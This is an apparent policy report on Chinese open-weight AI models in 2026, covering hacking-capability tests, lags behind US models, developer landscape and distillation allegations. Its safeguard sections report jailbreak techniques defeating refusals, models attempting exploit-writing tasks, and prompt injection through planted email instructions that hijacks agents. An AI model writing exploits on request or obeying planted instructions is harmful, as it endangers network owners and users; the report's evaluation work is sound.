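Kimi K3's uneven results matter because people who want to limit the publication of weights mostly fear particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Government testers have measured hacking fairly well but have published much less about biology and chemistry.

### How Kimi K3 did at hacking

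CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. They call the results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a small selection of tests.

The first was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a copy of V8 with a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, a program that attacks through the flaw. It earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is running any code the attacker likes, which in effect means taking over the target.

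The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The agencies compared K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, and with the leading American models, which they didn't name. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American models' average on ExploitBench.

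| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (per cent) | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Network steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*The US figures are averages over several models, and the network steps are averages over repeated attempts.*

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run real network would be harder to attack.

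The testers switched off the American models' outer filters to measure the models' full capabilities. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to limit the publishing of weights, because anyone who downloaded an American model could run it without the filters too. But the results overstate how much American models could help criminals today, since ordinary customers get the filtered versions.

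K3 was also fewer months behind the leading American models than its scores suggest. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell short of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 41 per cent in CAISI's run of ExploitBench. That puts K3 roughly three to five months behind, although the estimate depends heavily on one benchmark. The American lead in scores was so large because GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured.

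### The lag in hacking since 2025

Chinese models were further behind a year earlier. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so they are worth checking against another source. In its own tests, UK AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking for most of 2025.

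UK AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* how it reached its newer estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to others that need an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

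Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model and changing only the later training. On Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54 per cent for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

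This makes a test on release day look less reassuring. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 accurately enough in July, but with extra training the published weights could support much more hacking skill than CAISI found. Few people outside a large lab could have done that training, though a state agency might have been able to.

Testers disagree about how far GLM-5.3 was behind the leading American systems. The US government estimated around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

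In the newest British test, the institute ran Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger defences, which answers part of the criticism of the old network. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well on three of them as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so it trailed Mythos 5 by about four months for paying customers and five for anyone who needed the weights. The institute thinks the gap has "broadly held", but the July finding that Chinese open models couldn't do what the best American models did in April is now out of date.

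### When the dangerous skill lags by a different amount

Two Chinese models have official estimates for both general ability and hacking, and later ones have estimates for hacking only.

| Model | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | 5 on short tasks, over 7 on a simulated network |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
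| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | – | 4 (US government) or 6–7 (Epoch AI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | – | About 4 |

*Lags in months at first release. The general lags are CAISI's. The hacking lags for the first two models and K3.1 Pro are based on UK AISI's tests.*

Chinese models don't consistently lag further behind American ones in hacking than in general ability. V4 and GLM-5.2 lagged less on short hacking tasks than they did in general ability. V4 did worse on CAISI's own hacking test, solving an estimated 32 per cent of the problems, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. K3, by contrast, was months behind in hacking, although some general indexes put it within weeks of the American frontier in July.

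The difference between a model's general lag and its hacking lag affects how long a US limit would delay publication of each ability. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a Chinese lab publishes within a 24-month horizon, and that K3's general lag was one month and its hacking lag four. A limit would then keep general ability at that level unpublished for 5.6 months on average, and hacking skill for 8 months. Someone who judged the limit by K3's general scores would give up on it too early. For GLM-5.2, which had a general lag of six months and a hacking lag of four, the same approach would overestimate the delay for hacking skill, at 9.6 months instead of 8.

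A rule that expired once a Chinese open model matched the American average would have the same fault. By the most favourable index, it might have expired in July, when American models could fully exploit about half of the ExploitBench flaws and no tested open model could exploit any. A rule tied to a test of hacking skill would have lasted longer and left American developers free to publish models that were strong in general but poor at hacking.

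The effect of a limit on publishing weights depends on which hacking skill it targets. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card gives results for eight Chinese and American models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws. All eight scored between 77 and 85 per cent, with GLM-5.3 first and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 78.5. Scores on the same card for ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, range from 24 to 78. By August, a limit meant to keep flaw-finding out of circulation would have been pointless, but one aimed at exploit writing would still have kept some capability from being released.

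It isn't clear why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. The Decoder suggested distillation. This is plausible, since American companies filter what their models will write about hacking, and a lab that trained on those models' outputs would see few good examples. But GLM-5.3 made its gains through reinforcement learning on practice tasks, so a lack of American examples can't hold a Chinese lab back for long.

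### Biology and chemistry

Fear of biological weapons is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit, and the one with the least evidence. The most relevant government result is in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so a fluent but useless answer would have counted against the model as much as a dangerous one.

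SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses.

CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 cover science questions but not help with weapons. The joint test of K3 covered only hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. None of these tests, including the one of GLM-5.2, measured help with chemical weapons. There is therefore no government estimate of the lag for biological or chemical weapons. It could be close to zero, as it was when Chinese models matched gpt-oss on practical biological knowledge in 2025, or much longer than the lag in hacking. A limit aimed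 at these dangers might be the most useful kind or have no effect. CAISI could narrow the range by testing models on biology as it already does on hacking.

### What the safeguards stopped

Government tests of safeguards measure a model as its developer released it. In September 2025 DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

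GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, and the public techniques CAISI tried made little difference. But it never refused any of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks either. CAISI regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models, because it tested them with their refusal training intact.

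Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. However, the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it refused none of the attack tasks.

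CAISI also tests whether models resist outsiders who plant instructions in an email or document to take over someone else's AI agent. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey such instructions. By 2026, no publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, though CAISI's searches for new attacks still succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. This weakness endangers a model's users, so it is a reason to limit use rather than publication. It should also be easier to fix in an open model, because the owner has no reason to remove the protection.

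### What Chinese developers test before release

Chinese developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how safe they are. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. It reported three hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.3, but the model card still has no results for safeguards. DeepSeek did discuss R1's safety in the later version of its paper, well after publishing the weights.

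Z.ai nevertheless held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to run safety tests and strengthen safeguards. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this was apparently the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the training is built into the weights. During the delay, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

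CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but anonymised most of its results. Because the public doesn't learn which models did badly, a foreign government can't use ratings like these to decide whether a particular Chinese release has made an American limit pointless. American practice varies too, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard anywhere for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

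### Weaker models with weaker safeguards

A less capable model can be more dangerous if it does whatever it is told. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, but GLM-5.2 completed the same kind of work without refusing. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." On this view, a criminal in July 2026 had more to gain from K3 than from an American model with more than twice its ExploitBench score, and the Chinese models' lag in capability is a poor measure of present danger.

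Low prices add to the danger because attackers can make up for a model's poor reliability by trying repeatedly. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. If K3's true success rate on that network was one in ten, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

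Evidence of actual attacks is harder to find. Nathan Lambert, of the Interconnects newsletter, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware. The attacks on South Korean banks, which reportedly used a DeepSeek model, suggest that the danger is real.

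If Papadatos is right, much of the present danger comes from weights that a US limit on publishing can't cover. But his argument is also a reason not to publish the strongest American models, since that would combine their greater skill with removable safeguards. In July, no tested open model had both. If Anthropic had wanted to publish Mythos 5's weights in June, a US limit would have kept the public from getting that level of hacking skill for about five months, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

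## How many Chinese developers publish near-frontier weights

The five-month delay in that example ended when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept them closed, the delay would have lasted until another developer published an equally good model, so it matters how many others are close behind. Stanford HAI counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, but only a few of them are near the frontier at any one time.

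### Counting by distance from the leader

One workable definition of "near-frontier" is a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index within ten points of the best model customers can use. The index's current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. The table covers only models with published weights, and applies this definition and a looser one of 20 points to five dates in 2026.

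| Date | Best available model's score | Chinese developers, with points behind | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 53 | Z.ai 3, Moonshot 6 | 2 | 2 |
| April | 60 | Moonshot 6, Xiaomi 6, DeepSeek 8, Z.ai 10 | 4 | 4 |
| June | 56 | DeepSeek 12, MiniMax 12, Moonshot 13, Xiaomi 14 | 0 | 4 |
| September | 53 | Moonshot 9, Z.ai 9, Alibaba 13, DeepSeek 17 | 2 | 4 |
| November | 65 | Moonshot 19, DeepSeek 32, Z.ai 33, Xiaomi 35, InclusionAI 35 | 0 | 1 |

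*The February and April counts are minimums, as are the June and September counts within 20 points, because the published results name only the leading open models. Z.ai's April figure uses its February score. The June leader leaves out Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 60 but was unavailable.*

The February scores come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The September scores for Moonshot and Z.ai come from The Code, a newsletter that reproduced Artificial Analysis's results.

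The number of Chinese developers with open-weight models within ten points of the leader varies between zero and four, and much of that variation comes from changes to the index. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By June, the same two models were 12 points apart on a new version of the index. It happened again in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro went from three points behind the leader to 12 within days. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

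The newer versions of the index are probably the better guide. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of it, and Chinese models have tended to do worse on questions their developers couldn't have seen. The new version also shows wider gaps between models that scored close together on the old one. Alibaba's small Qwen3.8 27B, which had almost matched GLM-5.2 in August, scored 20 in November, 12 points behind GLM-5.3.

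The November count also fell because the top score rose. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model a score of 65, seven points more than October's best. Moonshot still qualified in November if "near-frontier" means less than six months behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on a separate index that tracks progress.

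### Counting by comparison with American open models

Someone choosing a model to download may care less about how far a Chinese model is behind closed American models than about whether it beats the best American open one. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, met that standard in August 2025. Their models scored higher than OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-120b in the results that Willison (2025) quotes.

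In the December 2025 rankings, five Chinese developers had near-frontier open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, but only two, Moonshot and Alibaba, had them on the Artificial Analysis index. The other three on Chatbot Arena were Z.ai, DeepSeek and the food-delivery company Meituan. DeepSeek had dropped off the Artificial Analysis list since August, presumably because the index had changed, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were still the same models.

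Three Chinese developers were publishing near-frontier weights in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, scores Moonshot at 46, DeepSeek at 33 and Z.ai at 32. The best American open model, Inkling 2 Small from the start-up Thinking Machines, scores 31, so only Moonshot's lead over it is large enough to mean much.

The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Many business tasks don't need a near-frontier model, so a count of developers whose models companies find useful will be higher than a count of those near the frontier.

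### The releases since R1

The main open releases after DeepSeek's R1 came at a rate of about one a month.

| Date | Open releases |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| June 2025 | Baidu's Ernie 4.5 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 |
| September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.6 |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek's V3.2 |
| January 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
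| February 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| April 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek's V4 Pro |
| By June 2026 | MiniMax's M3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, InclusionAI's Ling 3.1 Flash |
| November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The lead among open models changed often. Moonshot held it in January 2026 and lost it to Z.ai in February. Moonshot and Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, shared it in April. By mid-June, DeepSeek and MiniMax were a point ahead of Moonshot, partly because of a new version of the index, since DeepSeek's model hadn't changed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 then ranked first among open models and third among all available ones, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

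Neither Xiaomi nor MiniMax had a model among the 25 best open ones in Stanford HAI's December 2025 ranking. Within about six months, both had shared the lead. A list of the current leaders therefore leaves out some developers who could replace them.

The table below describes the seven developers that appeared in the 2026 counts.

| Developer | Recent leading open model | Released | Weights (used per token) | Licence | Owner |
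|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Private, with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 552 billion (16 billion) | MIT (R1) | Private, controlled by its founder |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | MIT (GLM-5.2) | Listed in Hong Kong |
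| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October 2026 | 1 trillion (42 billion) | – | Listed in Hong Kong |
| InclusionAI | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | October 2026 | 560 billion (25 billion) | – | Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 2.4T | By September 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | M3 | By June 2026 | – | – | Listed in Hong Kong |

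*A model name after a licence means that the licence is that of an earlier release.*

Stanford HAI names Tencent, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun as open developers, but none of them had a model in its top 25 open models. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models before the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5. In December 2025 a Baidu model tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, but no Baidu model was in the open top 25, so the company was apparently keeping its best model closed. Meituan's LongCat-Flash made the top 25, but no Meituan model was among the leaders in the 2026 results.

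### Shared investors

The seven developers don't all make decisions independently, because investments link several of them. Tencent has invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had the three best open models in November 2026. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and Z.ai while competing with both, and is also affiliated with InclusionAI's owner.

DeepSeek used to be the exception because its founder's hedge fund financed it. It first took outside investment in June 2026, in a round that raised over $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

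DeepSeek raised a second round in the autumn, and the details appeared in company records in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle. Tencent supplied about 9.6 per cent of the vehicle's money, which gives it 1.7 per cent of DeepSeek, or roughly 4 per cent with its earlier investment. An affiliate of Meituan, another open developer, also took a small stake.

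Stakes of this size don't let Tencent decide what DeepSeek publishes. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the June round as strengthening Liang's control. The investors matter more because they will all eventually want a return, which puts common pressure on the developers to charge for models. Z.ai and MiniMax have answered to public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek has hired a broker to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai.

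Stanford HAI says the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on other developers, such as Baidu, to publish theirs. That pressure would weaken if the leading developers closed their models, which is another reason not to treat the labs' decisions as independent.

### State money

The House Homeland Security Committee and Stanford HAI describe the Chinese government's role differently. The committee says in its November report that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. One of the main findings of the report, which has an annex on state support, is that publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Its Republican chairmen announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee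 on China, 2026).

A Stanford HAI brief from a year earlier gives the companies more of the credit. It found that DeepSeek had succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support", and that the government had helped open developers mostly by training engineers, funding research and supporting computing infrastructure. Some local governments had begun offering money to AI projects that work with open-source communities. Christopher Manning and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped write the brief, research language models, and academics in that field benefit from having weights to study.

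The committees' description has since become more accurate. China's national AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the second. They included China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, whose investment works out at about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Z.ai already had state investors in 2025.

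None of this proves that the state decides which weights DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes. DeepSeek had already released R1 and V4 before it took any of this money, so state investment can't explain why it began publishing. The committees' claim that state money helps developers stay in business while they give away their main product is better supported.

### Shared methods

Chinese labs also build on each other's published research. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which saves computation on long documents by processing only the most relevant parts instead of comparing every token with every other. Z.ai modified the technique for GLM-5.2 to make longer inputs practical. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design was also particularly effective.

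If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights and papers, its rivals would have one less competitor, but they would also lose access to its future methods and might take longer to reach each new level of capability. The effect would be gradual, because they could still use everything DeepSeek had already published. If a company withheld only its weights and kept publishing papers, the others would lose very little.

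### What developers elsewhere publish

The best open model from outside China in November, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion weights and scored only two points below DeepSeek's. Mistral Large 4, from France, scored 26. K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, and Beam 1.0, from the American start-up Reflection, each scored 18. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14, but it has only 120 billion weights and is much cheaper to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, but it is over a year old.

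These scores give a rough idea of what people could download if some developers had published nothing recently.

| Who publishes | Best open model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Everyone except Moonshot | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33 | 32 |
| Nobody in China | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 34 |
| Nobody in China or the United States | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 39 |

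*Based on Artificial Analysis's scores for November 2026. The table ignores older models that people could still download.*

If Moonshot alone had not published its weights, the best open model would have scored 13 points lower. If every other Chinese developer had also withheld theirs, the score would have fallen by only two more points.

Moonshot was ahead in November, but in September its Kimi K3 had the same score as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about a month after Moonshot published K3's, so if Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people would have waited about that long for an equivalent. The other open developers might take longer to match K3.1 Pro, but the lead changed often in 2026, which suggests that one of them eventually will. One company's withdrawal would therefore usually delay access to equivalent open weights by weeks or months, and by longer when that company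 is as far ahead as Moonshot was in November.

### One government over all of them

A decision by Beijing would be harder to get around. Five of the six best open models in November came from China, and all their developers need the government's goodwill. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees their public AI services in China. A company that wants to list in Shanghai, as DeepSeek may, also needs the securities regulator's consent.

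According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese government used its power over technology companies when it began a broad crackdown on internet platforms in late 2020, and has since reportedly restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives. In December 2025, Stanford HAI saw no sign that Beijing was about to turn against open weights, but thought that a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to act quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

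A Chinese government order to stop publishing weights would probably end most near-frontier releases, regardless of who owned the companies. It couldn't withdraw K3.1 Pro or other weights already online, and developers in France, Abu Dhabi and the United States could keep publishing.

Without Chinese open-weight models, a US publishing limit would have more effect, though less than one might expect, because American companies were publishing little near the frontier. In that case, a limit strict enough to cover Inkling 2 Small would have lowered the best open score in November from 31 to 26. The limit's value would depend on what American companies would otherwise have published later, and they might publish less without Chinese competition.

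## How far Chinese models depend on American models and chips

The Chinese government could order an end to most near-frontier open releases. The US government cannot, but it may be able to slow them, since Chinese developers train partly on answers from American models and often on American-designed chips. By November 2026, both were getting harder to obtain because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy and the US government had restricted the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

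### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer can question it through an app or programming interface without having its weights.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further, and could then reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

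Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese labs got around this restriction by buying access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

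A lab can use a teacher model for more than collecting answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which is one way to get the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Other labs can have the teacher model invent practice tasks. These uses make it hard to separate copying from original work. For example, GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from reinforcement learning on practice tasks, which an American model could have written or graded, though no public evidence shows that Z.ai used one this way.

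Distillation is limited because the programming interface returns text, not the weights, and the companies hide much of their models' reasoning. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The largest campaign that Anthropic has alleged involved 151 million exchanges. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is 151 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. This suggests that a student model has to learn most of what it knows from other data. Late in training, though, a relatively small number of good examples can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 to turn ordinary Llama and Qwen models into good reasoners.

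### The allegations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train its next generation of models, and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic made its first detailed accusations 11 days later, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it accused seven China-based labs of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

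| Developer | Reported | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | – |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | – |

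*Anthropic's allegations. The two Moonshot figures may overlap.*

The Alibaba figure covers May to July 2026 and averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

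Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for chip controls. But other American developers have made similar accusations. Mahmood listed Google and xAI alongside Anthropic in written testimony to the House in April 2026.

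Some Chinese researchers have also openly described distilling American models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. It is safe to say that Chinese developers distil American models, but the scale is less certain, and the effect on their models is less certain still.

The House Homeland Security Committee went further in November. It lists as one of its five findings that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The word "apparent" overstates the point, because a model that gains a skill through distillation still has that skill. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can use it to attack a network regardless of where Moonshot got its training data.

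### China's replies and the trade-secret sanctions

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

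The companies have said little. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters about its researchers' papers. In the later version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't deliberately added such data in the last stage of that training. DeepSeek's statement partly answers the accusation about R1's base model, but it predates the 2026 allegations.

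In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese firms over stolen AI trade secrets, in a case unrelated to distillation. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and four investment entities. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023 and promoted its ability to copy Google's AI infrastructure. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, provided Zhisuan's first funding. A US jury convicted Ding of stealing Google's secrets in 2026. None of the five firms develops a leading model, so the sanctions are unlikely to delay any open release.

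China's commerce ministry condemned the US sanctions. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese labs' advances depend on distillation "in significant part", which is compatible with either view.

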